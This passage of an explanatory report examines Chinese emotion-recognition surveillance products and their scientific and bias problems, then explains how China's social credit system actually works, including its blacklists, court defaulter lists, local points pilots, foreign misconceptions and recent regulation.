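Most of these products draw on the ideas of the American psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued from the 1960s that people in all cultures express a few basic emotions with the same facial expressions, a view known as basic emotion theory. Ekman and a colleague also argued that very brief expressions, now called micro-expressions, reveal feelings that a person is trying to hide.

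Other psychologists have disputed both ideas for decades. Some found that Ekman's experiments had given participants hints about the expected answers. In 2019 a panel led by Lisa Feldman Barrett reviewed about 1,000 papers and concluded that attempts to read feelings from facial movements alone, without context, were "at best incomplete and at worst entirely lack validity." The panel said better algorithms would not fix this, because facial movements do not reliably indicate feelings. A separate analysis of earlier studies found that six emotions, including fear and anger, were only weakly associated with their supposed expressions. A weak association may appear in an average across thousands of people but be almost useless for judging one person.

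The software can also reproduce its makers' biases. Lauren Rhue, an American researcher, ran official photographs of professional basketball players through a program by the Chinese company Megvii. It rated Black players as twice as angry as white ones, and a Microsoft program rated them as three times as angry.

Vendors reply that they no longer depend on the face alone. Their newer systems combine it with voice, posture, pulse and sometimes blood oxygen or body temperature. This reasonably answers part of the criticism, because a second signal can correct the first if they fail for different reasons. For example, the sound of a laugh may help software interpret an ambiguous smile.

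But for police, the extra signals tend to mislead in the same way. A racing pulse, a strained voice and a tense face all suggest that someone is agitated, but not why. An innocent person under interrogation has good reason to be frightened. Researchers on lying call mistaking that fear for guilt the "Othello error," after Shakespeare's character, who takes his wife's distress as proof of guilt. Software that combines all three signs could reach the wrong conclusion with higher confidence. ARTICLE 19 found that the Chinese security literature often attributed false alarms to people faking emotions. Customs officials in Wenzhou, however, acknowledged that poor lighting and the ordinary anxiety and fatigue of travel could affect the results.

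The individual signals are not very strong either. A developer quoted by the Global Times said a system that diagnoses depression from a person's voice was nearly 70 percent accurate. Research on some contactless sensors is only beginning. Biometric Update's *Researchers claim mmWave biometrics enable privacy preserving emotion recognition dataset*, from April 2026, describes an emotion dataset recorded with millimeter-wave radar, which can detect vital signs at a distance. The dataset's creators say researchers had nothing comparable before.

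A convincing test of a combined system would compare its findings with independently established facts, such as whether a suspect committed the crime, and count the innocent people it flagged. Neither the Yiwu arrests nor Miaodong's 80 percent figure comes close to meeting this standard.

### The call for a ban

ARTICLE 19 wants China to ban the development, sale and use of emotion recognition. It wants other governments to do the same and to ban its import and export, and it wants companies to stop working on it. It argues mainly that the technology does not work and that it violates rights such as privacy and free expression. The rights argument would hold even if the technology worked. Police could use a reliable emotion reader to find out who disliked them, which would be worse in some respects than a faulty one, though a faulty one can still do harm if officers believe it.

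Several Chinese education experts preferred more research to a ban. He Shanyun of Zhejiang University thought schools could reduce the pressure on students to perform for the cameras by not using the results to reward or punish them.

Much of ARTICLE 19's evidence comes from marketing and local news, so it is better on what companies were selling than on how widely anyone used the products. The group acknowledges that some of the 27 companies may have closed. Alpha Hawkeye ran pilots at stations in Beijing, Hangzhou and Urumqi, but the company was vague about whether they included emotion recognition or only face recognition. Another vendor supplied equipment to Sharp Eyes, but its website did not indicate whether that equipment could read emotions. Lenovo sold education technology in more than a dozen provinces, but emotion recognition was an optional module, so those sales don't show how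 many schools used it.

Other reports suggest that the technology is in use but do not measure that use. In AI Now Institute's *Smile for the camera*, Ahmed describes Chinese malls using it on "hundreds, potentially thousands of people a day." According to the Taipei Times (2021), Taigusys, which markets its systems as a way to prevent violence among prisoners, has also installed them at police checkpoints and in care homes. A company representative said that technology could have prevented a 2020 attack in Guangxi in which a security guard stabbed 41 people. In *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs*, Wakefield reported for BBC News that a Chinese software company had tested its product on members of that minority.

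### The 2026 police fairs

Companies were still promoting such products to police in 2026, though with more emphasis on vital signs. At an international police equipment fair in Beijing in June, exhibitors said their devices could assess a suspect's physical health, mental state and risk level (Zhang, 2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*). Tiandy, a camera maker from Tianjin, showed a camera that it said could measure the heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and blood flow of six people at once if they stood in front of it for about ten seconds. The company recommended putting four in an interrogation waiting area, enough to cover two dozen people.

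Tiandy said the results were more than 90 percent accurate. Visitors could see readings beside their own faces, with abnormal ones in yellow or red, but checking their accuracy would require a comparison with medical monitors. Even with perfect readings, the cause of someone's high blood pressure would remain unknown. Tiandy said the system could also warn of a medical emergency or flag an officer who questioned a suspect alone. These uses don't depend on reading emotions, and they might protect detainees if anyone acted on the alerts.

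A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security organized the September fair in Lianyungang, Jiangsu province, and more than 100 companies took part, according to Xinhua's *В Ляньюньгане открылась 3-я выставка технологий и оборудования в области общественной безопасности* (2026). The exhibits included facial analysis and AI lie detection, but robots and aircraft got much of the attention. *Public security tech expo in Lianyungang showcases hummingbird flying vehicles* (Wang and Liang, 2026) highlights the machines overhead and the humanoid robots and robot dogs on the floor.

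One of the dogs can fire a net at a person who raises a knife. Its maker, Nexwise, says it has trained the dog to respond on its own to more than 200 situations, including "suspicious or hostile behaviour," according to *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026). A camera can see a raised knife, but recognizing suspicious behavior poses the same problem as it did for the station and classroom systems. Tay reports sales to 30 cities in nine provinces, and patrols in Ningxia, Guangxi and the city of Zhuhai.

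## What does the social credit system do, and why is it so often misdescribed?

Officials use the social credit system mainly to make businesses and debtors obey laws, contracts and court orders. It does not give every citizen a score. Most of its penalties apply to people and firms on blacklists, which are published lists of those found to have broken specified rules. In *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study for the Berlin research institute MERICS, Drinhausen and Brussee (2021) judged police data platforms more invasive and less constrained than the social credit system.

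### Origins and the 2014 plan

The system began as a way to help banks lend. In the early 1990s, many rural people and small firms had no documented financial history, so the authorities tried to develop credit ratings. Brussee writes in *China's social credit score* that officials later drew on foreign models such as FICO in the United States and Schufa in Germany.

From about 2011, the government wanted the system to address much more than bad loans. China had suffered repeated scandals over unsafe food, pollution and unpaid wages. It had laws against all of these, but enforcement was weak, and an offender caught in one province could start again in the next. Brussee explains in *China's social credit system is actually quite boring* that agencies were supposed to solve this by sharing records and keeping nationwide blacklists.

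The State Council's plan for 2014 to 2020 turned these ideas into a national program covering companies, individuals, social organizations and government bodies, but not Party organizations. Each person or organization would have one identification number, so that agencies could find past violations and add their own restrictions to the original penalty. By 2020, 47 institutions were running overlapping projects, and MERICS called the result a "system of systems." Many foreign reports had wrongly described 2020 as the year a single national system would start.

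### Credit records, blacklists and company ratings

The oldest part of the system is ordinary financial credit reporting. The central bank keeps a registry of loans and repayments, which lenders use much as they would use a credit bureau elsewhere. A missed payment can make a mortgage harder to get, but it does not by itself stop anyone from boarding a train.

Regulators keep separate blacklists for areas such as food safety, the environment and wages. When a regulator blacklists a company for a severe violation, it can also punish the company's legal representative and the staff directly responsible, so that they can't just open a new firm. Agencies also publish "red lists" of those they want to reward, which follow fewer common standards than the blacklists. Zhengzhou red-listed every hospital assigned to treat Covid-19 patients, rewarding them for work the government had required.

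The lists are less connected than the slogan "once proven untrustworthy, restrictions should apply everywhere" implies. MERICS found that only 10 to 25 percent of the records in various regulators' blacklist databases reached the central ones. It also found a foreign company whose serious offense appeared on one official platform but was missing from another that should have listed it.

Companies do receive ratings. The national market regulator set out to grade them from A to D, and Zhejiang province gives firms an overall credit score. Officials use these ratings to decide how closely to supervise a company, but they don't blacklist firms for a low score. The ratings can reward political loyalty as well as compliance. The legal scholars Lin and Milhaupt found that politically connected firms in Zhejiang scored higher than otherwise similar ones because a "social responsibility" category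 gave credit for government awards and donations to Party-approved causes. Alibaba had the top score in the province while regulators were pursuing it for monopolistic behavior.

### From an unpaid judgment to a travel ban

The courts' judgment defaulter list is the part of the social credit system most likely to affect an individual. About 75 percent of the people and firms on blacklists nationally are there because they ignored a court order, according to Brussee.

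Suppose a court orders a shop owner to repay a supplier 200,000 yuan (about $29,000), and the owner misses the deadline. The supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment, and the court tells the owner to declare any assets. The court can already restrict the owner's spending at this point, but it must find bad faith before it can put the owner on the defaulter list. Under the Supreme People's Court's rules, as revised in 2017, this means that the owner is able to pay but refuses, or evades enforcement in some other way, such as by hiding assets.

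The court then publishes the owner's name. Airlines and railways check ID numbers when they sell tickets, so they will refuse to sell the owner a flight or a seat on a high-speed train. The owner can still take slower trains, but can't stay in luxury hotels, buy property or send a child to an expensive private school. MERICS's *Central Planning, Local Experiments* (2017) notes that similar limits apply to the representatives of blacklisted companies.

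If the owner pays, the court must remove the name within three working days. An owner who can pay but refuses has no fixed date for removal, while one who hides assets is normally listed for two years, which the court can extend. Anyone who thinks the listing is a mistake can ask the court to correct it. The court makes these decisions without using points.

Wealthy debtors face restrictions too. In November 2019, authorities barred Wang Sicong, the son of a billionaire property developer, from first-class flights, high-speed trains and luxury purchases over an unpaid debt. Groot's *Schemes, Dreams and Nightmares* reports that some places also show debtors' faces on public screens or send alerts to the phones of people nearby.

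Groot puts Wang among some 23 million people punished in this way, but that figure probably counts blocked ticket purchases, not individuals. In 2019 the Associated Press reported that the authorities had blocked 17.5 million air ticket purchases and 5.5 million train ticket purchases in 2018, and one person may be blocked many times. Brussee gives an estimate of about 10 million blacklisted people and companies in 2021.

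### What points changed in Rongcheng

Rongcheng, a small city in Shandong province, had a system much closer to the popular image of social credit. Residents started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose them for everyday conduct. Volunteers reported on their neighbors, who lost points for quarreling or leaving snow on their porches. The city also planned deductions for littering and jaywalking.

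The benefits were modest. Foreign Policy reported in 2018 that residents with the top grade could borrow public bikes without a deposit, got about $50 off their winter heating and received better terms on bank loans. Someone who lost a few points over a snowy porch could miss out on these perks, a much lighter penalty than a court's ban on flying.

Some other cities adopted or planned harsher rules. Suining, in Jiangsu province, reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government and for online comments. Suzhou planned to penalize cheating in video games but never did. State media criticized several of these pilots for restricting people's legal rights or for punishing conduct unrelated to credit.

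In 2019 the central government said that cities could not use scores to penalize citizens. Rongcheng changed its rules in 2021 so that residents had to apply to join and could only earn rewards. Most people have ignored such schemes where they are voluntary. MERICS found that about 15 percent of residents had activated an account in Hangzhou, 5 percent in Xiamen and 1.5 percent in Wuhu, and that even fewer used theirs regularly.

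### How a private score became a national one

The best-known Chinese score, Sesame Credit, came from a company. Ant, the financial affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, launched it in 2015. Users who joined got a score from 350 to 950, based partly on their shopping and payments, and a good score could let them rent an apartment without a deposit.

Ant's Sesame Credit was easy to mistake for a government project because the central bank had invited Ant and seven other companies to prepare to offer personal credit ratings, and the Supreme People's Court shared its defaulter list with Sesame. But in 2017 the central bank refused to license any of the eight. According to the Dutch site ChinaTalk, the bank thought Sesame collected more data than it needed and had a conflict of interest, probably because users could raise their scores by spending money with Alibaba.

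By then foreign commentators were conflating the two systems. In October 2015 the American Civil Liberties Union warned of a citizen score from 350 to 950 that would become mandatory by 2020. This combined Sesame's scale with the end date of the State Council's plan. ChinaFile's *Is Big Data Increasing Beijing's Capacity for Control?* (2016) introduced a debate by describing a government using big data to develop credit scoring systems. In October 2018 US Vice President Mike Pence described the "Social Credit Score" as "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life."

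Later versions of the story added cameras. Brussee writes that some commentators imagined an algorithm that combined AI cameras with internet surveillance to decide everyone's place in society. One claim, from a collection of European parliamentary speeches and online comments, was that anyone whose score dropped to 950 would face re-education, although 950 is the highest possible score on Sesame's scale.

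European law reflects the same fear. The European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that rate people by their behavior or personal traits if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or in an unrelated part of life. The act does not mention China, and the ban would probably not cover a court that lists a debtor without using AI. Scoring people for quarreling with neighbors would be closer to what it prohibits, but only if an AI system did it.

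China has joined a United Nations pledge against using AI for social scoring. Brussee notes that this puzzled people who believed the country already had a social scoring system.

### What researchers found

Researchers who read the Chinese rules have for years rejected the idea that the system is a single score. Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer who translates Chinese legislation, argued in 2017 that foreign reports had treated separate programs as one. In a 2018 paper, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University described the system as an ecosystem of initiatives with a similar logic, and called it a relatively crude tool despite official talk of AI.

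MERICS researchers collected 1,456 documents that national and provincial authorities published between 2003 and 2020, along with about 1,000 from cities. They counted how often the national and provincial documents mentioned each kind of target. Drinhausen and Brussee report that companies accounted for 73.3 percent of mentions, government bodies for 13.3 percent, individuals for 10.3 percent and social organizations for the rest.

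These shares measure official attention, not the number of people affected. The study also estimated that the authorities blacklisted 1 to 2 percent of companies each year, compared with 0.15 to 0.3 percent of citizens, so a company ran a much higher risk. But although the system is mostly about business, more individuals than companies seem to end up on its lists. The citizens' share is about 2 to 4 million people, while 1 to 2 percent of China's roughly 40 million companies is under a million.

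The system also used little automation. Some of the government's 28 model cities relied on Excel sheets and the messaging app WeChat, and some published their blacklists as images, which other offices' software could not easily read. These cities claimed to have gathered 10 billion pieces of data, more than 70 per resident. MERICS found that at most one or two per resident had anything to do with credit. It suggested that local officials had good reason to report large numbers because doing so might help them win promotion.

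*Trust is good, control is better*, Knight's doctoral thesis at Leiden (2025), attributes the social credit system's uneven results to competing agencies and to tension between central plans and local practice. Knight calls Western coverage "far more 'Black Mirror' than the system itself," a reference to the dystopian television series. But Knight does not consider the system harmless, and describes it as a place where "algorithms, data, and moral judgement meet."

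In early 2018, Genia Kostka of the Free University of Berlin surveyed 2,209 internet users in China and found that about 80 percent approved of social credit systems, while 1 percent disapproved. The survey asked about commercial systems as well as government ones, and far more respondents knew they had used the commercial ones. It left out people who were not online, and some respondents may have hesitated to criticize a government policy. People can also approve of social credit and still fear its blacklists. In a China Youth Daily poll cited by MERICS, 83.9 percent of respondents were afraid of being blacklisted without knowing it.

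### Penalties without fair process

Correcting the myth of the score can make the blacklists sound milder than they are. A travel ban is a serious penalty, and courts have imposed restrictions over very small debts. In 2019, Wuhan's courts announced that they had barred someone from leaving the country over a debt of 593.55 yuan, less than $100.

The lists enforce bad laws and judgments as well as good ones. In 2017 the investigative journalist Liu Hu discovered that he could not buy a plane ticket because a court had listed him after he lost a defamation case. The listing penalized a critic of officials, even though no algorithm had rated his articles. In Inner Mongolia, authorities threatened to blacklist parents who kept their children out of school to protest lessons in Mandarin.

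During the pandemic, local officials applied the idea of credit even more broadly. Some cities blacklisted people for not wearing a mask. Anqing, one of the model cities, blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid-19 patient. Chinese media criticized several of these decisions as arbitrary. Later guidance reserved the most serious category for grave violations such as major threats to health and safety, but MERICS judged that the legal safeguards against wrongful penalties were underdeveloped.

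The idea of scoring citizens came partly from Chinese policy. In late 2016 the State Council said it would "explore the establishment of a personal integrity score management system." It later restricted such scores, but the pilots show that some officials wanted to shape private behavior well beyond what the law required. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an academic essay, warned that a unified system would rest on the belief that "the good citizen can be engineered into society" with the right algorithms. *From Datafication to Data State* (2021) treats social credit as part of a "data state" able to monitor, evaluate and control its subjects comprehensively.

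These critics describe the government's aims better than they describe what it had built. Their concern is still reasonable, because poor data sharing is a practical obstacle that Beijing has been trying to remove, and it gives citizens no legal protection. Brussee doubts that a universal score will follow, because the government has little need for one. Most people already obey the rules, and the police have more efficient tools against dissidents.

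### New rules, but no national law

In March 2025 the Party leadership and the State Council issued 23 measures to make the system more uniform and improve the sharing of records. New rules on credit repair, which is how a person or firm clears its record, took effect in April 2026. They follow a 2025 State Council plan under which ordinary violations stay public for three months to a year and serious ones for one to three years. This should help people and firms that had no clear way off a regulator's list, though the courts have their own rules for those who fail to comply with judgments.

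The latest ratings plan, the *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*, is about companies. The State Council's General Office released it in spring 2026, and it aims to combine the government's evaluations with those of commercial rating firms. Lexiscn's *State Council Issues Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System* (2026) says the goal is to gradually form one unified system. If the plan works, Chinese companies may end up with something close to the single rating that foreigners imagined for citizens.

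A national social credit law has been in preparation since at least 2020 but is still a draft. In January 2026, NPC Observer's page tracking the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*, listed it as not yet enacted. The national legislature's 2026 work plan, revised in April, does not include it among the bills due for review or in preparation. Lawmakers can add bills during the year, but the omission suggests this one is not a priority.

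Without a national law, provinces are writing their own. In May 2026, Meng Qian, the head of Fujian's development and reform commission, presented a draft regulation to the provincial legislature. Meng reported that Fujian had gathered 5.185 billion pieces of credit information, more than 100 per resident, and that poor data sharing, inconsistent penalties and weak protection of people's rights were increasingly serious problems. MERICS had described much the same problems five years earlier.

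A warning that AI could turn the social credit system into a surveillance tool has revived older fears about the system. Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, gave the warning in a study published in the Journal of Sichuan Normal University in October 2026. *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, summarizes a South China Morning Post report on the study.

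Lin argues that ratings based on people's online and offline activity could help agencies predict risks, but could also become a tool of behavioral surveillance without strict limits on data and official power. Even ratings with no direct legal effect can affect how lenders, hospitals and government programs treat people. In one of the study's examples, a platform in Anhui province combines government data to find poor households that may need welfare.

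According to IANS, the study describes a fragmented set of systems and notes that only a limited number of cities rate their residents' behavior, though the headline sounds like a warning about an existing national rating of citizens. Lin worries about what could happen if officials applied AI to such ratings more widely. The Anhui platform shows that agencies are already combining data on individuals for reasons that have little to do with blacklists.
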